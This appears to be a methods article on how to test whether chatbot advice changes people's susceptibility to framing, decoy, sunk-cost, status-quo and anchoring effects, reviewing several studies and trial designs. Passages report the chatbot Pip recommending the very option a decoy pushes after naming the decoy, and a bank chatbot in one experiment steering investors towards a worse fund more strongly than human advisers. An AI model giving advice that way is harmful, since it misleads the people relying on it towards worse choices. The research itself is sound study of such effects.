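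In the shown group, 15% chose print and online when there was no decoy. Regularity fails if that share was higher with the decoy present, which it would be unless about 30% of people chose print alone. It seems unlikely that so many would choose an option plainly worse than another at the same price. Pip's advice therefore probably did cause a violation of regularity, but confirming this requires the share who chose print and online with the decoy present, which the regression doesn't measure. If it did cause one, "amplified the decoy effect" would be the wrong description, because people without AI showed no such violation.

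BIT measured the share of people choosing the cheap subscription because the two expensive ones bring in the same revenue, which makes this a sensible measure for a publisher. The advice cut that share by about 13 points when the decoy was on the menu and raised it by about 7 points when it was not, so it was good for business only with the decoy. D is the difference between these two effects, 20 points.

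BIT's tests of Pip suggest an explanation. When the menu had two options, Pip could describe the expensive one as a "price anchor" intended to make the other look cheap, which made it seem like a trick and pushed people towards the cheap one. BIT considers this a misuse of the idea of anchoring. When the menu had three options, Pip correctly identified the decoy and warned that it pushes people towards print and online, but then recommended print and online as "the most logical choice, based on a direct comparison". That is the comparison the decoy is meant to prompt. An adviser that favours the cheap subscription on the short menu and print and online on the long one violates contraction independence even before anybody acts on its advice.

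No one had paid or told Pip to sell expensive subscriptions, so this is not exploitation. The example does show that a chatbot can name a bias and still give advice that reflects it. Newer models may handle the magazine question better, and BIT dates its conclusion to August 2025.

### People who left before the end

The groups were random at the start of the survey but may not have been by the end, because Pip took up people's time and more people left the groups that had it. The median participant needed about 6 minutes without AI and nearly 10 in the shown and reflective groups. The share who finished was 94% with no AI, 83% in the optional group, 70% in the shown group and 65% in the reflective group. People who finished tended to be younger than those who left, and were less likely to have a job and more likely to have an above-average income.

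If the people who gave up on Pip were impatient, and impatient people are also the most easily swayed by money already spent, the shown group would have lost these people while the group without AI kept them. The shown group would then look less biased even if the advice had no effect on anyone. The people who finished in each group were similar in age, education and other background characteristics, but nobody measured impatience.

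*Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (Lee, 2008) presents a way to work out how bad this problem could be. Lee wanted to know whether Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people, raised hourly wages. But only people with jobs have a wage, and the programme affected who had a job. So he worked out how many extra people the programme had brought into the data, then removed that number from the top of the wage distribution and, in a separate calculation, from the bottom. The two results are the limits of what the true effect could be.

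The method compares only people who would be in the data either way. Let S(1) be 1 if a person would finish the survey with Pip and 0 if not, and let S(0) be the same for finishing without Pip. In this trial the method requires

S(0) ≥ S(1)

for everybody, meaning that anyone who would finish with Pip would also finish without it. *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) calls this assumption monotonicity, and states it in the opposite direction because it considers treatments that bring people into the data.

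BIT's figures for the hotel question can illustrate the steps. Of every 1,000 people who finished without AI, about 741 would also have finished in the shown group (70% divided by 94%, before rounding). The other 259 would have left. Nobody knows which 259, so the calculation tries the extremes:

| Per 1,000 who finished without AI | Paid £300 | Paid £30 |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the hotel | 520 | 226 |
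| Share keeping it if the 259 leavers had kept the hotel where possible | 261 of 741 (35%) | 0 of 741 (0%) |
| Share keeping it if the 259 leavers had all chosen the library | 520 of 741 (70%) | 226 of 741 (31%) |

Among the 741, the effect of the larger payment could therefore be as small as 5 points (35.2% minus 30.5%) or as large as 70 (70% minus 0%). In the shown group it was 16 points, so Pip's advice could have reduced the effect by as much as 54 points or increased it by up to about 11. For the taxi question, the same calculation gives a range from a reduction of 68 points to an increase of 2.

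BIT adapted Lee's method to its four groups and reached a similar conclusion. In the worst case, some of its results on each of these questions "could attenuate substantially or even reverse", including both the harmful result for the magazine and the helpful ones.

The worst case for the hotel question is extreme, because it requires that all the leavers would have kept the hotel after paying £300 and that none would have kept it after paying £30. For Pip's advice to have had no effect on the hotel question, the leavers' answers would have to differ by about 67 points between the two versions, four times the difference among people who stayed. For the taxi question, they would have to differ by about 95 points. Selection may well have exaggerated Pip's benefits, but it probably doesn't explain all of them, and it seems less likely to explain the taxi result than the hotel result.

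BIT also ran the regressions for each question on everyone who answered it, including people who left later and the fastest 5%. The results barely changed. This check accounts for people who dropped out after answering a question, but not for those who left before reaching it.

Monotonicity could fail as well, since some people may finish a survey only because they have a chatbot to talk to. Okamoto (2023), in *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds*, notes that it is sometimes unclear whether the assumption holds, and that many researchers find the bounds too wide to be informative even when it does. He proposes a weaker version of the assumption, and narrows the bounds by adding an assumption about the shape of the outcome distribution. In a trial with four groups, there is also the problem that some people who would finish with the optional Pip would not finish with the reflective one. *Lee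 Bounds with a Continuous Treatment in Sample Selection* (2024) extends the method to treatments with several levels by looking only at people who would be in the data at every level.

It's better to prevent a gap between the groups' completion rates, because the width of the bounds depends mostly on that gap and much less on how many people are missing overall. Ninety weeks into the Job Corps study, wages were missing for about 54% of people, but Lee could still put the programme's effect on wages between 4.2% and 4.3%. If the group without AI had spent as long on the survey as the group with Pip, more people in both groups might have dropped out, but BIT might have been able to draw firmer conclusions.

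### Designing a better comparison

The simplest way to equalise the burden is to give the group without AI a neutral text that states the facts of the problem. The text could be about as long as a typical chatbot reply and appear after a similar wait. This also makes D easier to interpret. If the text and the chatbot's reply both make choices more consistent, the cause may just be that people spent longer thinking. Walter (2026) used controls of this type in experiments on political polarisation, comparing a chatbot designed to reduce polarisation with a neutral chatbot, human persuaders and a static text.

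For some questions, the best control group is people who read the text that the AI worked from. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes a study in which people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the original human-written review. The summaries changed the review's sentiment in 26.5% of cases. Comparing people who read a summary with people who read nothing could not have separated the influence of the summary from that of the review.

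A group with human advisers shows whether an effect is particular to AI. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people to choose between two providers of an imaginary index fund, one that charged more for each purchase and one that took a larger share at the end. For any amount invested, one provider left the investor with more money however the market moved, but it was hard to see which. The adviser promoted a provider chosen at random.

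In an experiment by Greubel and colleagues, a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini raised the share of investors choosing the better provider by 23.6 percentage points, compared with no advice, when it promoted that provider, and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. Telling investors that the chatbot came from a bank with a financial interest did not weaken its influence. Human advisers who earned a commission also moved people in both directions, but the bank's chatbot moved them 9.9 points further when promoting the better provider and 13.6 points further when promoting the worse one. This comparison shows that much of the harm comes from having an adviser who wants to sell something, and that the chatbot added to it. The experiment scored choices against a right answer and did not vary the presentation, so it doesn't estimate D, but a test of D could use the same control groups.

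Another improvement is to vary what the person sees separately from what the AI sees. In BIT's trial, Pip always received the same version of the question as the participant. If £300 appeared on the participant's screen, it also appeared in Pip's instructions. The results therefore combine any direct effect of the version on people with any effect it had through Pip's advice. The effect through advice could be large for gain and loss wordings, since Zhang and colleagues found that such wordings often change what language models recommend.

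To separate the two routes, the tester tosses one coin for the saver's wording and another for the chatbot's. Suppose that these percentages then choose the share fund:

| | Chatbot reads about losses | Chatbot reads about years without a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Saver reads about losses | 40% | 62% |
| Saver reads about years without a loss | 48% | 70% |

If the tester had always used matching wordings, she would have seen only the 40% and the 70%, a presentation effect of 30 points. Without advice it was 10 points, so D would be 20 and the chatbot would seem to make people more sensitive to wording. The full table suggests something else. What the saver reads changes her choice by only 8 points, slightly less than without advice. The other 22 points come from how the chatbot's reply depends on the wording it was given. The remedy would be to put every question into a standard form before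 the model sees it, and teaching savers about framing would do little good. (The two routes may also interact, in which case 8 and 22 would depend on which row or column one looks at, so a tester should publish all four percentages.)

BIT's software would have made this fairly easy, because Pip received the question through hidden instructions and the ready-made message did not repeat its wording. But participants could rewrite the message and continue the chat for up to ten turns, so some might have copied in their own version of the question. A tester can limit the chat to a fixed first message or check the transcripts for such copying. The design also works only if the two versions are equivalent, because a chatbot given a question about a £300 payment would give confusing advice to someone who had paid £30.

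The tester should then compare people by the group she assigned them to, whether or not they used the AI. In BIT's optional group, people could answer without opening the chat. If the savers who click are mostly careful people who would have ignored the wording anyway, the presentation effect among them will be small, and the tester will wrongly credit the chatbot. Comparing everyone who could click with everyone who couldn't avoids this. Lee analysed Job Corps the same way, since people offered a place did not have to take it.

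This comparison measures the effect of a company offering a chatbot, which understates the effect on the people who use it. If offering the chatbot reduces the presentation effect by 6 points and 40% of people use it, the reduction among users is 6 / 0.4 = 15 points. This assumes that the offer has no effect on people who ignore it and that the wording doesn't influence who clicks.

Finally, the tester must decide whether each person sees one version or both. BIT showed each participant only one version of each question, so it can't tell which individuals would have switched. To find out, a tester can show the same people both versions, perhaps a week apart. Some people should see the same version twice, to measure how often answers change when the question doesn't. The chatbot also needs to start each session with no record of the last one, or it may remind people what they chose.

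A test can also have each participant answer some questions with AI and others without. Stable differences between people then cancel out, so the test needs fewer participants. But advice on one question may influence the answer to the next. On BIT's final questions, sunk cost and decoy effects did not differ detectably between the groups, which is some evidence against such carryover for those two biases. Someone who has learned a fact from a chatbot, though, such as how many babies are born each day, cannot go back to guessing it, so questions of that kind should come last or go to separate groups.

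## Which bias experiments carry over to AI advice

The BIT trial tested sunk costs, outcome bias, a random number and a decoy, but testers could adapt other psychology experiments to AI advice. Each can vary the presentation in the user's question, which may change the advice, or in the chatbot's reply, which may change the user's choice. Testing the effect of the question takes no human participants, because the tester can send a model two versions and compare the answers. Testing the effect of the reply does take participants, but the chatbot can present the options without recommending any.

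### When the user's wording changes the advice

Gain and loss wordings are the obvious place to start, and attribute framing is easier to adapt to AI advice than the disease problem. In attribute framing, the tester describes one feature of a single option favourably or unfavourably, as with the basketball player's made and missed shots. The disease problem uses risky-choice framing, in which people choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. Someone who asks a chatbot about a treatment or an investment often has no certain option, and wants to know whether to go ahead given some chance of success.

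Zhang and colleagues used this approach in FrameBench-HPS, a test of 240 scenarios. Each scenario asks about one action, such as starting a treatment or pursuing a refund. One version gives the chance of a good outcome, say 60%, and the other gives the 40% chance of not getting it. The seven models had to answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain" and score how risky the action was.

The recommendation changed in 2,153 of 6,644 comparisons (32.4%), but it switched between "yes" and "no" in only 42 (0.63%). In 1,301 cases the model answered "uncertain" to the gain wording and "no" to the loss wording. In another 681 it answered "yes" to the gain wording and "uncertain" to the loss wording. So about 92% of the changes were a single step towards caution when the question mentioned failure.

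Experiments on people usually report the difference between two shares, and these counts allow a similar figure for the models. The loss wording raised the share of "no" answers by 17 to 20 percentage points and lowered the share of "yes" answers by 8 to 11. These ranges cover every possible direction of the other 171 changes. A tester who counted only complete reversals would miss nearly all of these shifts. The difference between "no" and "uncertain" can matter a lot to a patient, who might drop the idea of a treatment after a "no" but ask a doctor about it after an "uncertain".

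Human readers could notice the difference too. Zhang and colleagues gave three people 140 pairs of replies without telling them which wording had produced which reply. On scales from 1 to 5, the raters scored replies to the loss wording as presenting more risk (3.51 on average, against 3.24) and as more directive (3.55 against 3.23). They saw no clear difference in how certain the replies sounded. The raters agreed with each other only moderately, and none of them had to make a decision using the advice.

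GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, changed its recommendation most often, at 63%. The other six models ranged from 22% to 33%, and without GPT-4o-mini the average falls to about 27%. The wording also mattered more when success was unlikely. The loss wording raised the models' own five-point risk scores by an average of 0.54 points when the chance of success was 20%, but by only 0.11 when it was 80%. A tester who asked only about options that were likely to succeed could therefore conclude that the wording hardly matters.

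Because fixed templates might exaggerate the effect, Zhang and colleagues rewrote 32 of the scenarios in a conversational style and put them to three of the models, three times each. The gain and loss versions got different recommendations in 34.2% of comparisons, while repeated answers to the same wording differed in 7.1%. When the researchers put the probabilities into a standard form that stated both the chance of success and the chance of failure, the rate of different recommendations fell to 6.7%, about the same as for repeated answers. Telling the models to work out both probabilities and rely on those lowered it only to 22.8%.

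Putting the two questions in a standard form makes them nearly identical, so the matching answers aren't surprising. The result is still useful. It confirms that the way the probability was expressed caused most of the disagreement, and a company could add this step to its chatbot without retraining the model.

The test has the same weakness as the human experiments on wording, but here the user is the speaker and the model is the listener. A woman who writes that a treatment has a 40% chance of not working may be hinting that she is worried, and her adviser could reasonably take that into account. Two annotators checked that each pair of prompts described the same decision with the same facts, but such a check cannot rule out that the wording hints at something about the person asking. Zhang and colleagues accept that different answers may sometimes be justified when a question leaves the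 user's preferences open.

The tester could state the preferences in both versions, for example by saying how much the woman would mind a failed treatment. If the answers still differ, her attitude to failure no longer justifies the difference. Stating the preferences would also help to separate sensitivity to wording from flattery, since a model that tells people what they seem to want to hear could also give different answers to the two versions.

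### When a model recommends one option but prices the other higher

Suppose two customers owe a shop owner money, and she must sell one of the debts to a debt collector. One customer has a 90% chance of paying £400 and the other a 20% chance of paying £1,800, so each debt is worth £360 on average. She asks a chatbot which to keep, and it recommends the £400 debt. In a separate conversation, she asks for the lowest price she should accept for each, and it gives a higher price for the £1,800 debt. The chatbot's advice shows the same preference reversal that Lichtenstein and Slovic found among gamblers.

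In 2026 a researcher looked for such reversals in four models: Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. The experiment used 28 pairs of bets, each pairing a safer bet with a modest prize and a riskier bet with a larger one. The researcher asked each model which bet it preferred and, separately, what price it would sell each one for. Every question started a new conversation, and the experiment took 25,920 requests in total.

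Since the choices and prices came from separate conversations, there was no natural way to pair a particular choice with a particular price. The analysis therefore uses rates. Let p be the share of answers that choose the safer bet, and q the share of price comparisons in which the safer bet gets the higher price. A choice and a price comparison drawn at random will conflict with probability

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q.

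If a model chooses the safer bet 80% of the time (p) but prices it higher only 35% of the time (q), its choices and prices, paired at random, conflict 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 59% of the time. This rate is hard to interpret by itself, because a model that answered every question by tossing a coin would score 50% without having any preference to reverse. A second figure, |p − q|, avoids this problem by giving the lowest conflict rate that any pairing of the answers could produce, which is 45% in the example and zero for the coin-tossing model.

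Most models let the user set how much reasoning they do before answering, and the experiment used the lowest and highest settings. These are the averages for its main question format:

| | Lowest reasoning setting | Highest reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|
| Choice and prices conflict | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Chose the safer bet, priced the riskier one higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose the riskier bet, priced the safer one higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
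| Lowest rate of conflict that the answers allow | 34.2% | 27.1% |

Most conflicts were in the direction Lichtenstein and Slovic predicted for people. More reasoning reduced the conflicts but did not eliminate them. Conflicts were rare in control questions where one bet dominated the other, so the models could compare bets when the comparison was easy.

The implications for advice are less clear. The researcher asked what the model itself would choose or charge, and a question about what a shop owner should do might get different answers. The models may also have learned the pattern from descriptions of the original experiments, which are more than fifty years old. No people took part, so the results can't show whether someone who takes advice from these models makes more reversals than someone who decides alone.

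A test with people would need four groups, as in the basic design for estimating D. Participants would either choose between options or price them, with or without a chatbot's help. The pricing task should ask for the lowest acceptable price and use a rule like the casino's. Otherwise, a sensible adviser may tell a seller to start high.

### When a chatbot presents the problem to people

In the second route, the chatbot's presentation influences a person's choice. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026) analysed the choices of 1,648 people, who each saw one version of one of six classic problems in a chat. The chatbot first asked about something unrelated, such as music or banking, and then described the problem and its options. It followed a script and gave no advice, so these experiments test whether the classic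 effects still occur in conversation, not whether AI advice changes them.

The results are in a unit called Cohen's h, which makes it easier to compare differences between shares that start from different levels:

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂.

A rise from 50% to 60% gives a Cohen's h of 0.20, and a rise from 50% to 75% gives 0.52. In the disease problem, the share fell from 72% to 22%, which gives an h of 1.05.

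The table compares the chatbot results with those of earlier questionnaire experiments. The figures for the last three problems come from Pilli and Nallur's *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026), which reports the same data more fully.

| Problem and what changes | Earlier experiment | Chatbot, after an easy conversation | Chatbot, after a demanding conversation |
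|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel rescue: lives saved or deaths | 0.19 (p = 0.46) | 0.21 (p = 0.39) | 0.73 (p = 0.001) |
| Restaurant: distance in miles or minutes | 0.27 (p < 0.001) | 0.29 (p = 0.16) | 0.14 (p = 0.55) |
| Car or public transport: with or without a note on emissions | 0.68 (p < 0.001) | 0.23 (p = 0.39) | 0.57 (p = 0.01) |
| Road safety budget: which split is already in place | 0.78 (p = 0.03) | 0.79 (p < 0.001) | 0.81 (p = 0.001) |
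| Inherited investment: which company it is in | 0.38 (p = 0.07) | 0.09 (p = 0.66) | 0.04 (p = 0.21) |
| College job: where the person already works | 1.26 (p < 0.001) | 0.47 (p = 0.04) | 0.59 (p = 0.001) |

The tunnel problem is a smaller version of the disease problem. An accident has trapped 100 people, and one plan saves 25 for certain while the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. The wording had little effect after an easy conversation, but the earlier experiment with this problem had not found a clear effect either. A test of whether advice weakens risky-choice framing would work better with a problem where framing has a large effect without advice.

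The transport problem attempts goal framing, which presents the same consequence as a benefit of acting or as a cost of not acting. One version had a note about the emissions people save by switching to public transport, and the other had no note. Anyone who learned something from the note had a reason to choose differently, so the two versions don't test invariance. In a matched pair, one version would present a certain amount of carbon dioxide as avoided by taking the bus, and the other would present the same amount as added by driving. The note also wrongly put the saving at about 9 kg a day and more than 21,700 kg a year, when 9 kg a day comes to less than 3,300 kg a year.

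The restaurant problem works as a test of units, though Pilli and Nallur class it as attribute framing. One restaurant is a shorter bus ride away, and the other has a better rating. Half of the participants read the distances as 5 and 9 miles, and the other half as 12 and 22 minutes. Everyone read the average speed of the bus, so each group could work out the other group's figures. People might doubt that a real bus keeps to its average speed, but they could infer little else from the unit, which makes this the best-matched pair of the six.

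The experiment did not show clearly whether the chatbot left the effect of the units unchanged, weakened it or removed it. Each version had only about 50 readers, and the effects were 0.29 and 0.14, compared with 0.27 in the earlier experiment. To turn this into a test of advice, a tester could have a chatbot give distances in miles to some people and in minutes to others, then recommend a restaurant, and compare the results with those of people who read the same figures without a recommendation.

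### The effect of a demanding conversation

Pilli and Nallur varied the earlier part of the chat to see whether mental effort makes people more sensitive to presentation. In the easy conversation, people answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether they liked pop music. In the demanding one, they compared four imaginary artists (or apps, or banks), each described in relation to the previous ones, and had to remember the details of the last. People rated the second conversation as much more mentally demanding.

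The effects of the tunnel wording and the emissions note were significant only after the demanding conversation, and Pilli and Nallur conclude that the effort strengthened them. But, as with D, showing that requires a test of the difference itself. Their confidence intervals for h are also about half as wide as they should be. The standard error of h is √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), or roughly 0.21 with 44 people per version. Using that figure, the increase in effect has a p-value of about 0.08 for the tunnel wording and 0.26 for the emissions note, so both increases could be due to chance. The demanding conversation made no detectable difference for the three problems about an existing state of affairs.

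Still, the idea is plausible, and Pilli and Nallur cite earlier experiments with similar results. It also matters when testers compare people with and without advice. A chatbot that asks a saver twenty questions before it recommends a fund may leave her too tired to notice that two descriptions match. If the group without AI doesn't answer similar questions, the tester could mistake the effect of tiredness for an effect of the advice.

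### Defaults and the status quo

The last three problems test status quo bias, a preference for keeping things as they are, and come from experiments that William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser published in 1988. In the college problem, some participants imagine that they teach at a prestigious college on the American east coast and have an offer from a less prestigious one on the west coast, where they are more likely to get a permanent job. Others imagine that they teach at the west coast college and have an offer from the east coast one.

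In the original experiment, 16 of 20 students (80%) chose the east coast college when they already worked there, compared with 8 of 38 (21%) when they worked at the other college. That gives the h of 1.26, compared with 0.47 in the chatbot version. The gap between the two results is larger than chance would usually produce (p is about 0.02), but it doesn't isolate the chatbot's effect on status quo bias because the participants also differed. The original participants were students at two American universities in the 1980s. Most participants in the chatbot version lived in the United Kingdom, and Pilli and Nallur (2025), in *The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making*, suggest that the two American coasts may have meant little to them. Measuring the chatbot's effect would require a comparison group that answered the same questions on an ordinary form at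 the same time.

That earlier paper reports an even smaller effect for the college problem, 0.20 after the easy conversation, which could be due to chance. This result is not a separate replication, because it comes from the same preregistered study as the 2026 results.

The investment problem showed no significant effect. Participants inherited money already invested in either a moderate-risk or a high-risk company, and could leave it there or switch. One possible reason is that most people wanted the moderate-risk company anyway. In Pilli and Nallur's 2025 paper, between 76% and 80% chose it after the easy conversation, whichever company the money started in.

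The makeup of the groups is also a reason for caution. Among those who had the easy conversation, 45 of the 58 people who inherited the moderate-risk investment were women, compared with 10 of the 54 who inherited the high-risk one. Random assignment would almost never produce such a gap. Pilli and Nallur adjusted their analysis for sex, age and country, but that can't correct for differences nobody measured. Some of the counts in their tables also seem to be swapped. The printed counts for this problem give an h of about 1.1, but exchanging two of them gives the reported 0.09.

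The investment problem states that taxes and fees for switching are insignificant. The college problem doesn't, and a lecturer who changes coasts has to move house and leave her friends. Someone deciding on a road safety budget could take the existing split as a sign that the experts had thought about it. So the two problems in which staying put can be sensible showed a clear effect, and the one that rules out switching costs showed none. With only three problems this might be a coincidence, but it is a good reason to make switching free in any test of advice.

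All three problems ask people to imagine a status quo. A closer test would have a pension chatbot place savers in one of two funds and let them switch with a single message. The chatbot would need to tell savers that a coin toss picked their starting fund, so that they don't take the placement as a recommendation. If savers still tended to stay in their starting fund, the tester could compare how strong that tendency is with and without advice.

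### The order of the options

Option order is probably the easiest part of the presentation to vary, since it only takes shuffling a list. Pilli and Nallur varied it in the versions of their problems that had no status quo, showing the options in one order to some people and in reverse to others. Their results combine the two orders, which keeps order from distorting the comparison but doesn't show how much it matters. The data are public, so anyone could analyze the orders separately, but if the groups split evenly, each order of a problem would have only 25 to 40 people. The researcher who tested the four models on bets balanced the order in the same way, so neither experiment estimates how much an option gains from being first on a chatbot's list.

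Order effects need two separate tests, one for the user's question and one for the chatbot's reply. In the first, the tester sends a model the same question with the options in different orders, and measures how much more often the recommendation changes than when identical requests are repeated. In the second, the chatbot lists the same options to every user in a random order, and the tester compares the share of users who choose an option when it is listed first with the share who choose it when it is listed last. The reply should say that the order is random. The tester should keep the descriptions equally long, because a model may write more about the option it describes first.

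### From the user's question to the user's choice

To find out whether a user's wording can change her choice by changing the advice, a study has to track both how the wording affects the advice and how that advice affects her choice. Zhang and colleagues didn't ask anyone to make a choice, and Pilli and Nallur used a chatbot that gave no advice. BIT's trial covered the whole path from wording to choice for sunk costs and outcome bias, but it couldn't separate the effect of the advice from the direct effect of the question.

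Suppose that 30% of people go ahead with a treatment after the chatbot answers "no", 50% after "uncertain" and 70% after "yes". Each step up this scale then adds 20 percentage points, somewhat less than the bank's chatbot achieved in the experiment by Greubel and colleagues. In FrameBench-HPS, the replies to 100 gain questions were between 27 and 29 steps higher in total than the replies to 100 loss questions, or 0.27 to 0.29 steps per question. By this rough calculation, the gain wording would raise the share of people who go ahead by between 5 and 6 points.

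That is much less than the 32.4% of recommendations that changed, because most changes were a single step and most people in this example would have made the same choice after either reply. A person who had read the loss wording herself, perhaps in a leaflet, might also respond to it directly, which would add to the effect. But she might ask a follow-up question that brings out the other probability, which would reduce it.

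The easiest way to replace these guesses with data is to reuse replies that a model has already written. The tester gives every participant the same description of a treatment, including both probabilities, and adds either the reply to the gain question or the reply to the loss question. Since all participants read the same facts, any difference in their choices must come from the replies. Zhang and colleagues already have 140 pairs of replies with human ratings. Testing these pairs would show whether people decide differently when replies differ in how risky or directive they seem.

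A more realistic experiment would let people write their own questions. The tester would randomise the wording of a leaflet, ask people to consult a chatbot about it, and record the question, the reply and the choice. Some people will copy the leaflet's wording, and others will turn "a 40% chance of failure" into "a 60% chance that it works" or leave the number out. If many people change or omit the figure, the leaflet's wording will affect the advice less than the wording did in FrameBench-HPS, where the model always received it unchanged.

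Pilli and Nallur tested whether language models could stand in for human participants, which would save money. They gave the models each participant's age, sex and other details, along with the conversation so far, and asked what that person would choose. Models from the GPT-4 family reproduced the overall pattern of biases fairly well. But when an even split of the road safety budget was already in place, 117 of 137 people kept it, while GPT-4.1 predicted that all 137 would. Its predictions were right for about 85% of the people but captured none of the variation between them.

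GPT-4.1's predictions also depended heavily on the prompt. For the transport problem without the emissions note, 38 of the 44 people who had been through the demanding conversation chose the car. GPT-4.1 predicted public transport for all 44 when it saw only the problem, and the car for all 44 when it saw the full conversation. A tester could use simulated participants to find mistakes in the materials, but simulated presentation effects can change this much with the prompt, so they can't replace effects measured on people.

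### Choosing a test

Attribute framing with probabilities seems the best choice for a first experiment on advice. FrameBench-HPS has ready-made scenarios, there is good evidence that the wording changes what models recommend, and most people would recognise the questions as ones they might ask. A test of units would be a good second experiment to run alongside it. Its effects may be smaller, but if people choose differently depending on whether they see miles or minutes, the difference is hard to defend as a reasonable inference. The ratings in the table are judgments based on the evidence above and assume that the tester takes the precautions in the second column.

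| Test | Equivalence of the versions | Evidence with AI | Ease of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky-choice framing | Fair, if the numbers are exact and a coin toss decides the wording | Pilli and Nallur found a clear effect only after a demanding conversation, and their chatbot gave no advice | Moderate, because the problem needs a certain option and a gamble |
| Attribute framing | Fair, if both versions state the user's preferences | Good for models, from Zhang and colleagues, but nobody made a choice | Easy |
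| Goal framing | Fair, if both versions state the same consequence | Poor, because only one version in the transport problem had the facts about emissions | Moderate, because matched pairs are hard to write |
| Status quo and defaults | Fair, if a coin toss sets the starting point and switching is free, but otherwise poor | Mixed, with clear effects in two of three imaginary problems | Moderate |
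| Option order | Good, if people know that the order is random | No estimate, because Pilli and Nallur combined the two orders | Very easy |
| Units | Good | Inconclusive, with about 50 people per version | Very easy |
| Choosing and pricing | Good, if the pricing rule rewards honesty | Fair for models, from one experiment on four of them without human participants | Hard, because people must understand the pricing rule |

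## Estimates pulled towards numbers supplied by AI

Advice often includes a number, such as the monthly income a saver will need in retirement or the chance that a treatment will work. A number that people see first can anchor their estimates, even if it has nothing to do with the question. Anchoring is hard to detect in AI advice because the AI's number is usually relevant, so a sensible person would also move towards it.

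### Two ways to measure the pull

A tester can show a high number to one random group and a low number to another, then ask both groups the same question. *An Experimental Study on Anchoring Effect of Consumers’ Price Judgment* gives the usual formula:

anchoring index = (median estimate after the high number − median estimate after the low number) / (high number − low number).

If savers who see £2,400 a month give a median estimate of £2,000, and those who see £1,200 give £1,640, the index is (2,000 − 1,640) / (2,400 − 1,200) = 0.3. An index of 0 means the numbers made no difference, and 1 means the medians differed by as much as the numbers did. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) gives a typical index of about 0.49 for people. A variant in *Cognitive Biases of Consumers’ Risk Perception of Foodborne Diseases in China* compares each group with people who saw no number, which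 shows whether high numbers shift estimates more than low ones.

Research on advice usually follows individuals instead. A person makes a first estimate I, sees the advice A and gives a final estimate F. Then

weight on advice = (F − I) / (A − I).

A saver who starts at £1,600, hears £2,400 from a chatbot and settles on £1,800 has given the advice a weight of 200 / 800 = 0.25. If everyone gives the advice a weight of w, the index is also about w. Each final estimate is then (1 − w)I + wA, where I is the first estimate and A is the advice. Random assignment makes the average first estimate about the same in both groups, so their average final estimates differ by about w times the gap between the numbers they were given.

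Weight on advice is undefined when the advice matches the first estimate, and it can fall below 0 or rise above 1. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*, which uses essentially the same ratio to score anchoring, dropped such values and lost 12.57% of its observations. Results also depend on how the weights are averaged. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 people revised their forecasts after advice from a company's AI, a personal AI or a human expert. The average weights were 0.38, 0.41 and 0.44, so the human seemed to have the most influence. A regression on the same kind of rounds gave 0.65, 0.55 and 0.55, with the company's AI highest. One likely reason is that this type of regression gives much more influence to rounds in which the advice was far from the first forecast.

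### How far a sensible person should move

Suppose a person's estimates typically miss the truth by σ_H and the AI's by σ_AI (both are standard deviations), neither errs systematically in one direction, and their errors are independent. The average of the two numbers with the smallest expected squared error gives the AI a weight of

w = (1/σ_AI²) / (1/σ_AI² + 1/σ_H²).

Each number is weighted in proportion to its precision, 1/σ². If the AI and the person are equally accurate, w is 0.5 and she should move halfway to the AI's number. If her typical error is 15 points and the AI's is 10, she should move 69% of the way. If those errors are swapped, she should move 31% of the way.

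The errors often won't be independent, for example because a doctor and an AI have looked at the same scan. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models this as an overlap between the information that the AI can use and the information that the person already has. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, the best weight becomes

w = (σ_H² − ρσ_Hσ_AI) / (σ_H² + σ_AI² − 2ρσ_Hσ_AI).

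If the two sources' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the 69% weight in the example rises to 86% and the 31% weight falls to 14%. When the sources are equally accurate, the best estimate is still halfway between theirs, but averaging improves accuracy less than it would if their errors were uncorrelated.

A weight of 0.5 can therefore be exactly right, but people can also give that weight to a number that contains no information. *Individual Differences in Anchoring Effect* created each anchor by moving a participant's own first estimate up or down by a set percentage, so the anchor added no information about the answer. For anchors up to 60% away, people ended up roughly halfway between their first estimate and the anchor. They may have taken the anchor for a hint. A coefficient near 0.5 therefore does not by itself show either bias or good judgment.

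In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people judged from photographs how likely someone was to be over 21. Those who were 10 points more confident in their own judgment gave the AI about 3 percentage points less weight, and those who thought the AI was 10 points more accurate gave it about 3 points more. Both differences are in the direction the formula recommends, provided the beliefs are correct.

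A reported figure of about 0.5 may also be a ratio of two weights. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026) reports 0.49 for an experiment on judging online information, which is the weight of one AI prediction divided by the weight of one private impression. The AI prediction therefore has only about a third of their combined weight.

### The pathology experiment

Pathologists often have to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, usually with a quick judgment by eye. Genetic tests can miss mutations if the percentage is too low. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology professionals estimate this percentage for 20 images. Over half of the participants had more than 15 years of experience. Two weeks later, the participants judged the same images again with an AI's prediction on the screen. In both rounds, half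 of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

In a regression predicting the expert's second estimate, the coefficients were 0.55 for the expert's first estimate and 0.44 for the AI's number, which Rosbach and colleagues interpret as a moderate anchoring effect. But the AI's number was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate in 297 of 531 comparisons (56%), so the two were probably about equally accurate, and a weight of 0.44 is about right, or slightly low, by the formula. The experts' average error also fell with AI, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

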